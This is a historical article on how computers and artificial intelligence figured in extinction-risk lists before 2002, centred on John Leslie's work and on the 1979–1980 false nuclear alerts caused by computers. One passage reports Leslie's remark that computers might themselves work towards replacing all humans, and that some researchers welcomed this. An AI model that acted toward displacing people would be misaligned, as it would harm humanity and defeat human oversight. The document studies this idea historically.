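# Artificial intelligence in lists of human extinction risks before 2002

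## What a list of extinction risks was before 2002

A list of extinction risks is a book or article that describes many ways humanity might die out or its civilisation might fall. Magazines were printing such lists by 1900, mostly of natural disasters. Later writers added weapons, pollution and new technology, and by 2000 the lists commonly included computers or robots. These works did not come out of an academic field. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in the encyclopedia entry *Extinction, Human* that human extinction had been studied less systematically than the life habits of the dung fly. Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, date the study of existential risk as a unified field to a paper Bostrom published in 2002.

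Four works from the two decades or so before that paper matter most here.

Isaac Asimov, a biochemistry professor better known for his science fiction, wrote *A Choice of Catastrophes* (1979) for general readers. He wanted to sort possible disasters by scale, from the death of the universe down to pollution, and identify the ones people could still prevent.

John Leslie, a philosopher at the University of Guelph, wrote *The End of the World* (1996) for both philosophers and lay readers, though the trade reviewer at Quill and Quire found it difficult to read. He tried to estimate how likely humanity was to die out soon, partly by using the doomsday argument, according to which our place in the order of human births makes early extinction more probable than we would otherwise think.

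*20 Ways the World Could End* (Powell and Martindale, 2000) appeared in Discover, an American popular science magazine. It was meant to amuse as well as inform, and its twentieth entry is that someone wakes up to find it was all a dream.

Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published *Why the future doesn't need us* in the technology magazine Wired in 2000. He warned against the new dangers of robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (building machines at the scale of molecules), and did not try to give a full list of dangers.

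### Extinction, collapse and existential risk

Human extinction is the death of every human being. A collapse of civilisation leaves survivors, possibly a great many, without most of their former institutions and technology. The old phrase "the end of the world" did not distinguish between the two, and often included the destruction of the planet as well. Fyfe (1900), in *How Will The World End?*, warned readers of Pearson's Magazine that it could mean either the annihilation of the Earth or the disappearance of human life from it. Asimov distinguished human extinction from the collapse of civilisation. According to a 1979 Kirkus review, he graded catastrophes into five classes, of which the fourth would destroy the human race and the fifth would destroy civilisation but leave a few people alive.

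The same kind of event can fall on either side of that line, depending on its size. Powell's example is an asteroid. One more than half a mile wide would start firestorms and then chill the planet with dust. People would probably survive, though civilisation might not. An asteroid five miles wide would cause extinctions on the same scale as the impact that may have wiped out the dinosaurs.

"Existential risk" is a third, later idea. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) sorted risks by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal), and used the term for risks that are both global and terminal. He defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". This includes a collapse with no recovery, even if some people survive, but excludes a dark age that ends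 after some centuries. If intelligent machines outlived every human being, Earth-originating intelligent life would still exist, so whether the outcome was an existential disaster would depend on one's view of the machines' prospects.

Bostrom, then at Yale, wrote a first version of the paper in 2001 and published it in March 2002. Asimov, Leslie, Powell and Joy wrote about extinction, catastrophe or doom before the term "existential risk" was in circulation. Even afterwards, the broad definition did not fully take hold. *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, an essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, observes that people more often use the phrase for extinction alone.

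### Which catalogue came first

Leslie's publisher, Routledge, advertised his book as the first comprehensive survey of the disasters that might end humanity. Beard and Torres instead call Asimov's book the first book-length non-fiction treatment of possible existential catastrophes. A year earlier, in *A Brief History of Existential Risk*, SJ Beard and Bronson (2023) had made the more careful claim that Asimov's was the first such book to classify and explore the entire range of them.

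The form is much older than either book. Fyfe's 1900 article already has most of its features, including the respectable authorities and the slightly gleeful tone. He reports Lord Kelvin's warning that burning fuel would use up the world's oxygen in three or four centuries, and Nikola Tesla's that electrical discharges might set the air alight. He also lists the cooling of the sun, collision with a comet, a new ice age, plague and a wheat famine predicted for 1931. Finally, he asks whether some lower creature might take man's place, and suggests ants, cuttlefish and very large crabs.

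A book-length list followed in 1930. Geoffrey Dennis's *The End of the World* considers comet, fire, water, drought, cold and "crash" (a collision with another heavenly body) in turn, and then asks when the end might come. Dennis gave cold 80 per cent of the likelihood, drought 15, fire 2 and the other three 1 each, but called the figures arbitrary and the table very unsatisfactory. He took the end to be certain and divided the likelihood among its causes, so the figures don't measure the chance of its coming soon, which is what Leslie wanted to know. Dennis specified that the figures applied to the end of man where that differed from the end of the globe.

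Magazines continued to publish the shorter form. Popular Science's *How The World Will End, According To 1939* describes the magazine's September 1939 paintings of four possible endings: fire, ice, an exploding moon and an asteroid over Manhattan. Kenneth Heuer's *The End of the World: A Scientific Inquiry*, a 220-page non-fiction book, appeared in 1953. In *Astronomy and Eschatology*, Wilson (1953) complained that any bookshop had many new books on human destiny and the end of the world.

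The claim that Asimov wrote the first non-fiction book on the subject looks wrong, because Dennis and Heuer wrote earlier ones. Dennis's book might not count, since it is as much a display of prose style as an inquiry, but Heuer's is hard to exclude. The narrower claim, that Asimov was the first to classify the whole range of risks, is more plausible. Dennis's table includes nothing that people might do to themselves, while Asimov's scheme runs from the physics of the universe to war and overpopulation. Routledge's claim for Leslie is the weakest of the three, since Asimov's survey had been in print for seventeen years. Leslie's book was new in trying to say how probable extinction was and whether it would matter.

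The idea that machines could cause human extinction began outside the lists and is older than they are. Beard and Bronson trace the first mention of human extinction by self-improving machines to "Darwin among the Machines", an 1863 essay by the novelist Samuel Butler. Butler's idea stayed in speculative writing for a long time, and Dennis did not include it among his six endings.

### How the accepted causes got onto the list

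According to Beard and Torres, until the second half of the twentieth century the only thing scientists agreed could annihilate humanity was the second law of thermodynamics, by which the universe eventually runs out of usable energy. The lists of 1979 to 2000 drew on several causes that scientists had since begun to take seriously.

Nuclear weapons came first. Moynihan (2020), in *How Humanity Came to Contemplate Its Possible Extinction*, starts this history in 1942, when the physicist Edward Teller feared that a fission bomb might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues soon set that fear aside, and radioactive fallout became the more lasting worry. The geneticist Hermann Muller had shown that radiation causes mutations, and in 1950 the physicist Leo Szilard described a "cobalt bomb" that might kill everything on the planet. In 1955 Muller joined Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and others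 in a manifesto warning that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race, with most people dying slowly of disease. In the early 1980s the main worry shifted from fallout to soot. Burning cities would send soot into the stratosphere, where it would block sunlight and cause harvests to fail across the world. The atmospheric scientist Richard Turco named this "nuclear winter", and in 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan told a mass readership that extinction was a real possibility. In his encyclopedia entry, Bostrom judges existing arsenals probably too small to kill everyone, but allows that nobody understood the effects on climate well enough to be sure.

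Environmental damage reached the lists more slowly, because most of the early warnings were about collapse. Soon after the Second World War, William Vogt and Fairfield Osborn wrote books on soil erosion, pollution and population growth. Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* (1962) put the contamination of the environment next to nuclear extinction as the central problem of the age. In 1968 Paul and Anne Ehrlich predicted hundreds of millions of deaths from starvation, and in 1972 the Club of Rome, a body of scientists, economists and officials, used a computer model to argue that growth would hit its limits within a century. These forecasts could all have come true without human extinction. The case for extinction rested on damage to things that everybody depends on. Scientists found the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and Leslie (1996), in *The end is nigh*, worried about what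 ultraviolet light would do to ocean plankton. He also worried that warming would release methane, which would cause more warming and release more methane. The electrical engineer Ronald Bracewell, reviewing Leslie's book, objected that people could retreat from polluted regions to clean ones, but then conceded, following Leslie, that some effects of pollution are global and might kill us all.

Lists of extinction risks had always included asteroids, but astronomers had dismissed the danger. Wilson, who worked at the Mount Wilson and Palomar observatories, estimated in 1953 that the worst realistic impact would devastate an area about the size of Texas. He thought astronomers knew the orbits of all the larger bodies and that none came near the Earth. He concluded that nature would not exterminate man "before he can perfect the means of doing the job for himself". In 1980 Luis and Walter Alvarez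 proposed that an asteroid had killed the dinosaurs by throwing up enough dust to stop photosynthesis. Many geologists resisted the idea until 1990, when the identification of a huge crater in Yucatán persuaded most of them. In the 1990s NASA took responsibility for tracking asteroids that might hit the Earth. The Alvarez paper also helped prompt research on nuclear winter, which would kill in much the same way as an asteroid impact.

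Physics experiments are the least clearly accepted cause. Leslie described two disasters that a future particle accelerator might set off. In one, a lump of quark matter (a hypothetical, very dense form of matter) converts everything it touches into more of itself. In the other, the experiment knocks empty space into a state of lower energy, and a bubble of destruction spreads at nearly the speed of light. The public heard of such fears when a London newspaper reported that a new collider on Long Island might make a black hole. The laboratory's director convened a panel, which dismissed the danger. But as Powell pointed out, the physicists ruled out a black hole or a collapse of the vacuum because their machine was too weak, which is less reassuring about more powerful machines. Bostrom thought these outcomes impossible on the best current theories, but he kept them on his list, reasoning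 that physicists run experiments because they do not know what will happen.

Leslie's headings show which risks were widely recognised by 1996. In his list, reproduced in Bracewell's review *Apocalypse sooner or later* (1996), nuclear war, ozone loss, the greenhouse effect and pollution are risks "already well recognised", while asteroids, physics experiments and computers are risks "often unrecognised".

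### What "computer", "robot" and "artificial intelligence" meant

To a general reader in the 1990s, a computer was mainly the machine on the desk, but also the unseen equipment behind banks, telephone networks and missile warning systems. People could see computers as dangerous without imagining that they had minds. Leslie moves within a few sentences from computers that control nuclear weapons, to information systems that might break down, to future computers cleverer than people, and he uses the same word for all of them.

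The word "robot" could mean a real machine, such as a factory arm or space probe, or the fictional kind that turns on its makers in films, television and comic books. The fictional kind was so familiar that Powell begins his entry on it by expressing boredom. Joy, who had spent his working life designing software and microprocessors, admits that he too had thought of sentient robots as science fiction until he talked with the inventor Ray Kurzweil in 1998. If even Joy thought so, most readers of Discover probably did too.

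"Artificial intelligence" was mainly the name of a research field, and Leslie uses it that way when he reports what "people working on artificial intelligence" expect. It did not yet suggest a product that ordinary people might talk to every day.

Two writers in particular forecast machines cleverer than humans. Hans Moravec, a leading robotics researcher and a founder of the robotics programme at Carnegie Mellon University, expected robots eventually to succeed the human race. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science fiction writer, gave the name "singularity" to the point at which greater-than-human intelligence makes the future unpredictable to us.

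## John Leslie's list and its entry on computers

Leslie lists the threats to human survival near the start of *The End of the World*, with a brief comment on each, and discusses them at length in the next two chapters. Those chapters are titled "War, Pollution, Disease" and "Other Dangers" in Routledge's outline of the book, and the entry on computers presumably belongs to the second. Leslie did not count a war or plague as doom if it spared one person in ten.

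Bracewell, an emeritus professor at Stanford, copied the headings of the list into his review of September 1996. Slightly shortened, they are:

| Group | Entries, in Leslie's order |
|---|---|
| Risks already well recognised | (1) nuclear war; (2) germ warfare; (3) chemical warfare; (4) loss of the ozone layer; (5) greenhouse warming; (6) pollution; (7) disease |
| Risks often unrecognised: natural disasters | (1) volcanoes; (2) asteroids and comets; (3) an extreme ice age, if the solar system passes through an interstellar cloud; (4) a nearby supernova; (5) other huge explosions in space; (6) the unpredictable breakdown of a complex system; (7) something nobody has thought of |
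| Risks often unrecognised: man-made disasters | (1) unwillingness to rear children; (2) genetic engineering; (3) nanotechnology; (4) computers; (5) some other technology, perhaps agricultural, that had become crucial to survival; (6) a new big bang in a laboratory; (7) an all-destroying phase transition, such as a vacuum collapse; (8) extraterrestrials; (9) something nobody has thought of |
| Risks from philosophy (examples) | threats associated with religions; Schopenhauer's pessimism; negative utilitarianism; the prisoner's dilemma |

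The groups and numbers do not rank the risks by likelihood. The man-made group begins with people's unwillingness to rear children, which Leslie thought a far-fetched route to extinction. He did point out that a world with Germany's birth rate would have no people left by AD 2400, according to a 1998 review by John J. Reilly that benespen later republished in *The Long View*. Reilly found the book "a bit of a mess" and thought Leslie had paid little attention to order or plausibility.

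Leslie declined to combine the separate risks mathematically, and at the end simply said what he felt inclined to believe about the total. Bracewell objected that actuaries combine risks all the time. Given the probability of each cause of death over the years, they can calculate life expectancy and the chance of dying in any year. Leslie's list lacks the numbers for such a calculation, so readers can't tell from it whether he thought computers more dangerous than, say, volcanoes.

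Leslie's list includes risks from philosophy as well as physical ones such as supernovas. The philosophical ideas couldn't kill anyone directly, but people who held them might be careless about human survival, or even want to end it. Leslie's example under religion was a politician in charge of the environment who was sure that the world would soon end in a Day of Judgement. One who was sure that God would keep the world safe for ever might be just as bad. The nineteenth-century philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer thought life held so much suffering that it would have been better if there had been no life. Negative utilitarians hold that reducing suffering matters more than increasing happiness, and on an extreme version of that view an empty world is better than one with any unhappy people in it. The prisoner's dilemma, which Leslie's last chapter pairs with nuclear revenge, is a problem in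 game theory in which two parties each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

One of the dangers Leslie connects with computers also depends on what people believe is worth preserving, so the boundary between the man-made and the philosophical risks is not firm.

### Computers and the neighbouring entries

Leslie's heading for the fourth man-made risk is "Disasters connected with computers". It does not mention artificial intelligence, but it is broad enough to cover both faulty machines and intelligent ones.

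Several other entries, such as the "breakdown of a complex system", also sound as though they might be about computers. Leslie listed that one among the natural disasters, between explosions in space and the unknown, so he presumably meant something like the living environment rather than a computer network. In his February 1996 article for Times Higher Education, he describes how such a collapse might happen. Warming, ozone loss, thousands of synthetic chemicals, the destruction of forests and wetlands, and farming that relies on a few species might together bring down the environment, even if none of them did so alone.

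Nanotechnology is closer to computing. Leslie explains that the tiny machines would carry miniature computers, which would let them make all sorts of things, including more of themselves. If they copied themselves without limit, they might consume the living world, a scenario known as grey goo. Leslie gave this disaster its own entry, separate from the one on computers, and it doesn't require the machines to be intelligent. He compares it to a "green scum disaster", in which a genetically modified organism reproduces so well that it chokes out everything else.

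The fifth man-made entry comes straight after the one on computers and overlaps with it. It covers some "other" technology that had become crucial to human survival. People who cannot live without a technology are in danger if it fails, whether it is a strain of wheat or a computer network. Leslie evidently thought of computers as one of several such technologies.

Bracewell, an engineer, copied out the entry on computers but did not discuss it. He was worried about overpopulation, which has no entry of its own on Leslie's list. He expected "mini-extinctions", in which some societies would fall back to conditions not much better than the Stone Age, though with plenty of scrap metal. He thought the real question was whether people could build institutions to curb population growth, and that it was pointless to care whether Leslie's theoretical arguments were convincing.

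### The computer passage in Leslie's 1996 article

Leslie's article appeared on 16 February 1996, about a month before the book. It covers most of the same dangers in continuous prose, and it explains what he meant by the computer entry more fully than any other source except the book.

Leslie gives a real case or a mechanism for most of the dangers. For disease he cites myxomatosis, which killed all but two in every thousand infected rabbits when it first reached Australia, and says we are lucky AIDS does not spread by coughing, as a related virus does in sheep. For biological weapons he describes an aggressor who splices genes to make a new disease, spreads it as an aerosol and vaccinates its own people, but the vaccine fails. He also addresses the usual argument against a quark-matter disaster, that cosmic rays would already have caused one if it were possible. He replies that cosmic rays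 would make only tiny lumps, high in the atmosphere, which might decay before they touched enough ordinary matter to grow.

Leslie discusses computers last in his survey of physical dangers. Just after saying that grey goo is probably two or three centuries away, he writes that full-sized computers, as opposed to miniature ones, "are what pose the main threat in the near future". He mentions no particular machine, accident or researcher in the passage.

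In the full sentence, Leslie contrasts miniature computers, a problem for later centuries, with ordinary ones, a problem now. The sentence directly follows the remark about how far off grey goo is. He almost certainly did not mean that computers were the most urgent danger facing humanity in 1996, although the words sound that way when quoted on their own.

The rest of the article fits this narrower reading. Leslie begins his survey with nuclear war. He writes that damage to the ozone layer "could really be disastrous", and that runaway greenhouse warming could be fatal. His later examples of how humanity might soon become extinct are nuclear war and the loss of the ozone layer. The summary under the article's headline mentions global warming, nuclear war and grey goo, but not full-sized computers.

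The broader reading has some support. Leslie wrote "the main threat", not "the nearer threat", and he wrote it after going through nearly all the other dangers. Computers also help to control nuclear weapons, so part of the danger of nuclear war is a danger from computers. But that argument puts computers at the top only by counting the danger of nuclear weapons as a danger from computers, and it does not show that Leslie ranked them there.

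Leslie's first specific charge is that computers control nuclear weapons "to a degree kept secret from us". He objects that the public cannot know how large a part computers play, but he does not claim that a computer could start a war by itself. Earlier in the article, he suggests that the danger of accidental war may be higher than ever, since the bombs still exist after the Soviet Union's collapse. He seems to have gone into more detail in the book, since John Allemang, who reviewed it for Quill and Quire, found the material on false alarms in military detection systems detailed and up to date.

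This is a simple form of computer failure that involves no machine intelligence. The computer gives its operators false information, or sets off something it should not, and the weapons cause the deaths. Leslie could just as well have discussed it under nuclear war, so his separate entry on computers counts some of the same danger twice.

**Information systems.** Leslie next writes that computers run increasingly important information systems, which might "break down catastrophically". He does not explain how such a breakdown could kill everyone. A country that lost its banking, telephones and food deliveries all at once might suffer terribly, but people lived without computers for nearly all of human history, and many would presumably survive without them again. Extinction would follow only if humanity had become so dependent on the systems that no group anywhere could survive without them.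 Leslie's entry on crucial technologies allows for such dependence, but he does not argue in the article that it existed in 1996 or soon would.

Leslie later offered some evidence. Smith (1998) records in the notes to his long review, *John Leslie, The End Of The World*, that Leslie privately answered one of his criticisms with a September 1996 press report on what became known as the millennium bug. Many programs stored only the last two digits of the year and might misread 2000 as 1900. The most extreme forecasts were that 45,000 mainframe computers would crash and whole societies would be paralysed. An American study estimated that preventing a global breakdown would cost around 600 billion dollars. The US Defense Department had warned that the country might be unable to respond to military threats and that some weapon systems could run out of control.

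This report came out six months after Leslie's book, so he could not have used it, but it is a good guide to the kind of failure he had in mind. It is weak evidence for an extinction risk. Paralysed societies would be a collapse of civilisation, which Leslie's standard does not count as doom. Weapons running out of control come closer to extinction, but only because they could lead to war. Nothing on that scale happened when the date changed.

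In the rest of the passage, which is about artificial intelligence, Leslie reports that people working in the field often expect computers to overtake humans during the twenty-first century. He neither endorses nor disputes the forecast. Even if it were correct, it would not by itself imply that anyone had to die, since cleverer machines might live alongside people or work for them.

According to Leslie, several of these researchers suggest that it might be a good thing if computers then replaced "absolutely all of us". The machines could be smarter and happier than humans and live longer. This would be human extinction in the strict sense, but its supporters regard it as an improvement. Hardly any other risk on Leslie's list has supporters who would welcome extinction. Nobody argues for an asteroid impact, and people who are prepared to fight a nuclear war do not usually want it to wipe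 out the species.

Leslie then adds that at least one expert "has announced that he is working towards this", which makes it a stated aim as well as an opinion that some researchers hold. Leslie does not say how far the expert had got, or whether he had any realistic means of achieving it.

The passage ends with the sentence "The computers might soon be working towards it themselves." This is the only place where Leslie suggests that machines might act to bring about human extinction, and he gives them no motive or method. The sentence could mean that they would compete with humans for resources, seize control by force, or continue a project that their makers had begun. Leslie's main concern in the passage is people who would willingly hand the world over.

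The word "soon" is also hard to reconcile with the forecast a few lines earlier, which gave computers the whole next century to overtake us. Perhaps Leslie meant soon after that, or soon for someone thinking about the next five hundred years.

### Whether the machines would be conscious

Leslie replies that the researchers who welcomed the replacement of humans by computers may be relying on "bad philosophy". He writes that it is far from clear that computers, however smart, would ever be truly conscious and so have lives worth living.

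Leslie's argument depends on distinguishing intelligence from consciousness. A machine might solve any problem a human can solve and still have no experiences. If so, it could not be happy, even if it said it was, and its long life would be of no value to it. A world in which such machines had replaced everyone might be full of activity, but nothing in it would be good or bad for anybody. The case for replacing humans with machines assumes that the machines would enjoy their lives, and Leslie thinks that assumption is unjustified.

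Leslie doubts whether machines would be conscious, but he does not claim that machine consciousness is impossible. His doubt affects whether it would be good for machines to replace humans, not how likely they are to do so, since unconscious machines might push humans aside just as effectively as conscious ones. If he is right, the danger is more serious, because humanity would have given up its place to things that gain nothing from it.

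Leslie cared about whether there would be good lives in the future, so he could not dismiss the proposal to replace humans with machines as easily as a philosopher who thought that only human beings mattered. Reilly reports Leslie's complaint that John Rawls's theory of justice, which is built on fairness, gives no reason to prefer a large population to a small one, or even to none. Someone who wants the future to contain many good lives has to take seriously the claim that machines could have better ones. Much of Leslie's case against replacement therefore depends on whether machines could be conscious, which he leaves open in the article.

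Leslie is more confident about a second piece of bad philosophy, found in some ethical theories, which implies that the extinction of all intelligent life would be no tragedy. Many philosophers regard ethics as a way of reducing conflict between whatever people exist. On this view, a merely possible person, who will never exist if humanity dies out, cannot have a right to be born, so letting extinction happen does not wrong that person. Leslie calls such doctrines "yet another threat to our survival", assuming that people listen to philosophers. As with enthusiasm for replacement, the danger is that people might be able to prevent extinction but see no reason to do so.

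It also matters for the doomsday argument whether intelligent machines count as our successors or as something else. In an email debate, the economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Re: Leslie's "The End of the World"*, went back to Leslie's book and objected to grouping "postbio" intelligences, which might live for thousands of years or far longer, with biological people when we ask how typical our place in history is. If they are a separate group, the argument could be right that biological humans will end soon, yet have no bearing on how long their successors will last.

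### The 1999 abstract

Three years after the book, Leslie (1999) summarised the dangers again in the abstract of *Risking human extinction*. Most of the list is familiar: nuclear and biological war, ozone loss, runaway warming, new diseases, genetic engineering, nanotechnology and an experiment at very high energies. It also includes the arguments of philosophers who see no duty to keep the human race in existence. Leslie now adds an environmental crisis caused by overpopulation.

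Leslie keeps only one of the computer dangers, which he describes as "computers replacing humans entirely, as some people think would be desirable". He leaves out computers that control nuclear weapons, information systems that break down, and the sentence about computers themselves working towards this replacement.

The abstract is too short to show that Leslie had changed his mind and come to see artificial intelligence as the real danger from computers. He had to fit his whole list into one sentence, and he may have thought that nuclear war already covered the computers that control the weapons. The omission of information systems is more interesting, because worry about the millennium bug was at its height in 1999. That was an obvious time to mention a breakdown if Leslie still thought one could cause human extinction, so perhaps he had come to think that people would survive it.

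Replacement by machines is the computer danger that best fits a list of extinction risks. Complete replacement would by definition leave no humans, whereas a computer failure would do so only through a nuclear war or an extreme dependence on technology. In the abstract, as in the article, Leslie stresses that some people would welcome being replaced.

### Whom Leslie was citing

In his article, Leslie names the cosmologists Brandon Carter and Richard Gott in connection with the doomsday argument and Margaret Thatcher in connection with biological weapons, but he names nobody who worked on artificial intelligence. He refers to the researchers who expected computers to overtake humans simply as "people", and to the man who was working towards the replacement of humans as an "expert".

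Leslie says that several researchers thought replacing humans might be a good thing, and any of them might be the expert who announced that he was working on it. Moravec is the obvious candidate because he forecast that robots would succeed us.

There is less reason to think the passage draws on Vinge. Leslie mentions machines that overtake humans, but that expectation was common in the field, as he says himself. He does not use the word "singularity" or discuss the future becoming unpredictable, which is the distinctive part of Vinge's idea. The phrase "grey goo" goes back to the engineer Eric Drexler's book *Engines of Creation* (1986), so Leslie knew Drexler's idea at least at second hand. This is relevant to his entry on nanotechnology, but not to the one on computers.

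The book is better documented than the article. Bracewell notes that its chapters on the dangers include references to the literature, and it also has a bibliography and an index of names. The reviewers do not say what these contain about computers. Bracewell, Allemang and Reilly mention no AI researcher, and Smith's notes contain none either. The only source for a computer danger in those notes is the press report on the millennium bug. It is therefore unconfirmed whether Leslie's computer entry cites Moravec, Vinge or Drexler, and who his expert is.

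## Computers that fail

The oldest danger that writers listed under "computers" is computer failure, which requires no machine intelligence. Leslie had such failures in mind when he mentioned nuclear weapons and information systems in his 1996 article, though he gave no examples. The computer scientist Alan Borning had already collected many in *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* (1987). He concluded that neither superpower could responsibly adopt weapons and policies that assumed its computers would never fail.

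### How a false warning could lead to war

A false warning had to pass through several stages before it could start a nuclear war. In the American system of around 1980, they were roughly these:

1. Satellites detected the heat of a missile's engine within seconds of launch. Radars in Alaska, Greenland and Britain could detect the missile itself within about 15 minutes, halfway through its flight from the Soviet Union.
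2. Computers analysed the signals. NORAD, the joint American and Canadian warning centre inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, sent its analysis to the other command posts.
3. Screens at those posts displayed the number and type of missiles. The posts included the Pentagon and the Nebraska headquarters of Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles.
4. Officers at the posts compared what they were seeing and decided whether to believe it. If they did, they brought in their superiors and finally the president.
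5. The president could order a launch. Nobody could call a missile back once it had gone.

The officers often had to carry out the fourth stage. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a 1980 report by Senators Hart and Goldwater, counted 78 conferences in 1979 to assess possible threats to North America, in addition to 1,544 routine ones. Between January 1979 and June 1980, four events led to a "threat assessment conference", which brought in people as senior as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The highest level of conference, which would have included the president, had never met.

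Errors could enter at any of the first three stages. On 5 October 1960 the radar in Greenland picked up the rising moon, and the warning system reported a massive Soviet attack with 99.9 percent certainty. According to Borning, nobody had thought about the moon when specifying the system's behavior. On 3 October 1979 another radar mistook a falling rocket body for a missile launched from a submarine off Oregon. The Pentagon called Colonel William Odom, a White House military aide, at four in the morning. Odom said the experience made him wonder how to use "the remaining four or five minutes" (National Security Archive, *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call*, 2022).

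### The false alerts of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979 someone fed a test tape containing a simulated attack into a NORAD computer that, through human error, was connected to the live warning system. Ten fighters took off from bases in the northern United States and Canada, and officers held a threat assessment conference. The alert lasted six minutes. It was unusually convincing because the screens showed the pattern operators would expect from an all-out attack (Wright 2015, *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*). Borning gave credit to the officers for noticing that a computer was malfunctioning, and to NORAD's procedures for requiring confirmation from an independent set of sensors.

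The story of the tape may be too simple. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) describes test software whose simulated attack somehow reached the regular warning display. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that the exact failure could not be reproduced.

The alert of 3 June 1980 had a different cause. In the early hours, SAC's screen showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and more 18 seconds later. SAC telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. SAC's duty controller still sent about 100 B-52 crews to their bombers to start the engines. SAC's screen cleared, then showed land-based missiles. The Pentagon's screen then showed submarine-launched ones. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off from Hawaii.

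The officers soon doubted the warning because NORAD's sensors were detecting nothing, the numbers followed no logical pattern, and different command posts were seeing different attacks. Borning wrote that they cancelled the alert after three minutes and 12 seconds. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) gives a 33-minute timeline based on declassified papers. Borning's figure may measure the time to NORAD's first all-clear, which came about three minutes in, but the threat assessment conference did not begin until about 20 minutes after that. Hart and Goldwater said the conference was held to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. According to the 2023 account, this explanation is far too generous, since the officers already thought the data were false.

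Investigators traced the fault to a cheap chip in the machine that sent NORAD's messages to the other posts. NORAD tested its lines by constantly sending filler messages, which had the same form as an attack warning but with zeros for the number of missiles. When the chip failed, it replaced some of the zeros with other digits, so that "000" could become "002" or "200". The system did not use standard methods for detecting transmission errors. NORAD also had no display of what it was sending, so its own screens stayed clear while those at other posts showed an attack.

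NORAD left the equipment in the same configuration, hoping that the fault would recur. It recurred on the afternoon of 6 June, and SAC crews started their engines again. The officers again saw that the displays fed directly by the sensors showed no attack. According to the 2023 timeline, NORAD formally ruled out an attack after about three and a half minutes, but SAC took 17 minutes to end its alert. NORAD then switched to a backup computer. It later changed the format of the test messages, added error checks and installed a display of its outgoing warnings. It had already moved software testing to a separate site after the 1979 alert, which cost 16 million dollars according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a General Accounting Office audit for Congress.

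Hart and Goldwater were sure that the June alerts had not brought the country close to war, and Borning thought the same of all three alerts. The auditors at GAO were more concerned, and testified in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The two judgements are compatible, because sending up aircraft too early is a premature reaction but is still several decisions away from firing a missile.

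Borning was more worried about a false alert during a crisis, when officers would be more likely to believe it. Soviet forces might also notice American bombers preparing to take off and raise their own alert, which would seem to confirm the original warning. He gave an example from November 1956, during the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising. In one night, American commanders in Europe heard of unidentified jets over Turkey, 100 Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down and a Soviet fleet on the move. The jets were swans, the fighters were part of an escort for the Syrian president, the bomber had mechanical trouble and the fleet was on a scheduled exercise.

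Designers cannot prepare for every such coincidence. In *Nuclear War and Computer-Generated Nuclear Alerts*, Campbell (1985) pointed out that the number of ways incidents can combine soon becomes too large for any computer to handle. Sixty incidents that may or may not happen have about a billion billion combinations.

### Launch on warning

A country with a launch-on-warning policy fires its missiles when its sensors indicate an attack, before any enemy warhead has exploded. The alternative is to ride out the attack before retaliating.

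The policy appealed to planners because missiles were becoming accurate enough to destroy other missiles in their silos. If the United States launched its missiles before Soviet warheads landed, the warheads would hit empty silos, and Moscow would have less reason to attack. Submarines at sea did not have this problem, but American doctrine required land-based missiles, bombers and submarines each to be able to retaliate.

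The difficulty was that a Soviet land-based missile took only about 30 minutes to arrive, and waiting for radar confirmation could use up half of that. A 1975 study cited by the National Security Archive (2019) estimated that American missiles would need about seven minutes to reach high altitude after the president's decision. That left perhaps eight minutes for officers to confer and the president to decide, and less if the attack came from submarines.

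Schaefer (1981), in *'Launch On Warning'*, collected objections from people who had worked on weapons and intelligence. Herbert York, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, complained that only a "preprogrammed President" would have a say. William Perry, who had run the Pentagon's research, said launch on warning amounted to handing over the decision to start a world war. Schaefer described it as leaving the decision to machines, although most versions let the president say yes or no. She thought this veto was nearly useless because the president would have no time to make an informed decision.

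The physicist Richard Garwin defended the policy as a deterrent. He proposed launching about 50 unarmed missiles that would explode only if they received a coded command in flight. He calculated that even with 1,000 stray signals a minute, accidental firing caused by random noise imitating the code would shorten the average human life by less than a tenth of a second. Borning accepted the calculation but thought it misleading because it left out most of what could go wrong. Garwin's plan relied on satellites alone, without confirmation from radar, and the Soviet Union might respond to 50 approaching missiles without waiting to learn whether they were armed.

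The United States added a quick-launch option to its war plan in the late 1970s. Odom argued in 1979 that the warning systems were not good enough to justify it, but the option stayed. Under Ronald Reagan, official policy was to avoid relying irrevocably on launch on warning, but to leave Soviet planners unsure what the United States would do.

The claim that launch on warning removed the human check is therefore true only of a fully automatic version. In the American version, a person still had to decide, though quickly and from data that computers had processed. The June 1980 alerts also show that a human check can be weak even without such a policy. According to the 2023 account, SAC sent crews to their bombers on 6 June even though everybody knew the system was producing false messages. The officers were following procedures designed for a surprise attack.

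### Breakdowns of information systems

A system can fail even when all its parts are working, as happened when the moon rose in 1960. Thompson, in *There Will Always Be Another Moonrise*, argued that such failures are unavoidable in complicated settings because nobody can anticipate every situation a system will meet. His everyday example is a program that bills a customer £0.00. The program follows its rules correctly, but its designers forgot about customers who owe nothing. A company can correct such a mistake afterwards, but after a nuclear launch there may be nobody left to correct it. Simulated tests don't solve the problem, since designers test only the situations they have thought of.

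The millennium bug, which Leslie raised in his private reply to Smith, was a fault of this sort. Programs would treat a two-digit year exactly as instructed even though the century had changed, so a system could fail without any component breaking. Many systems might also fail on the same date. Backups protect against a broken chip because two chips are unlikely to break at once, but a second computer running the same program has the same date fault.

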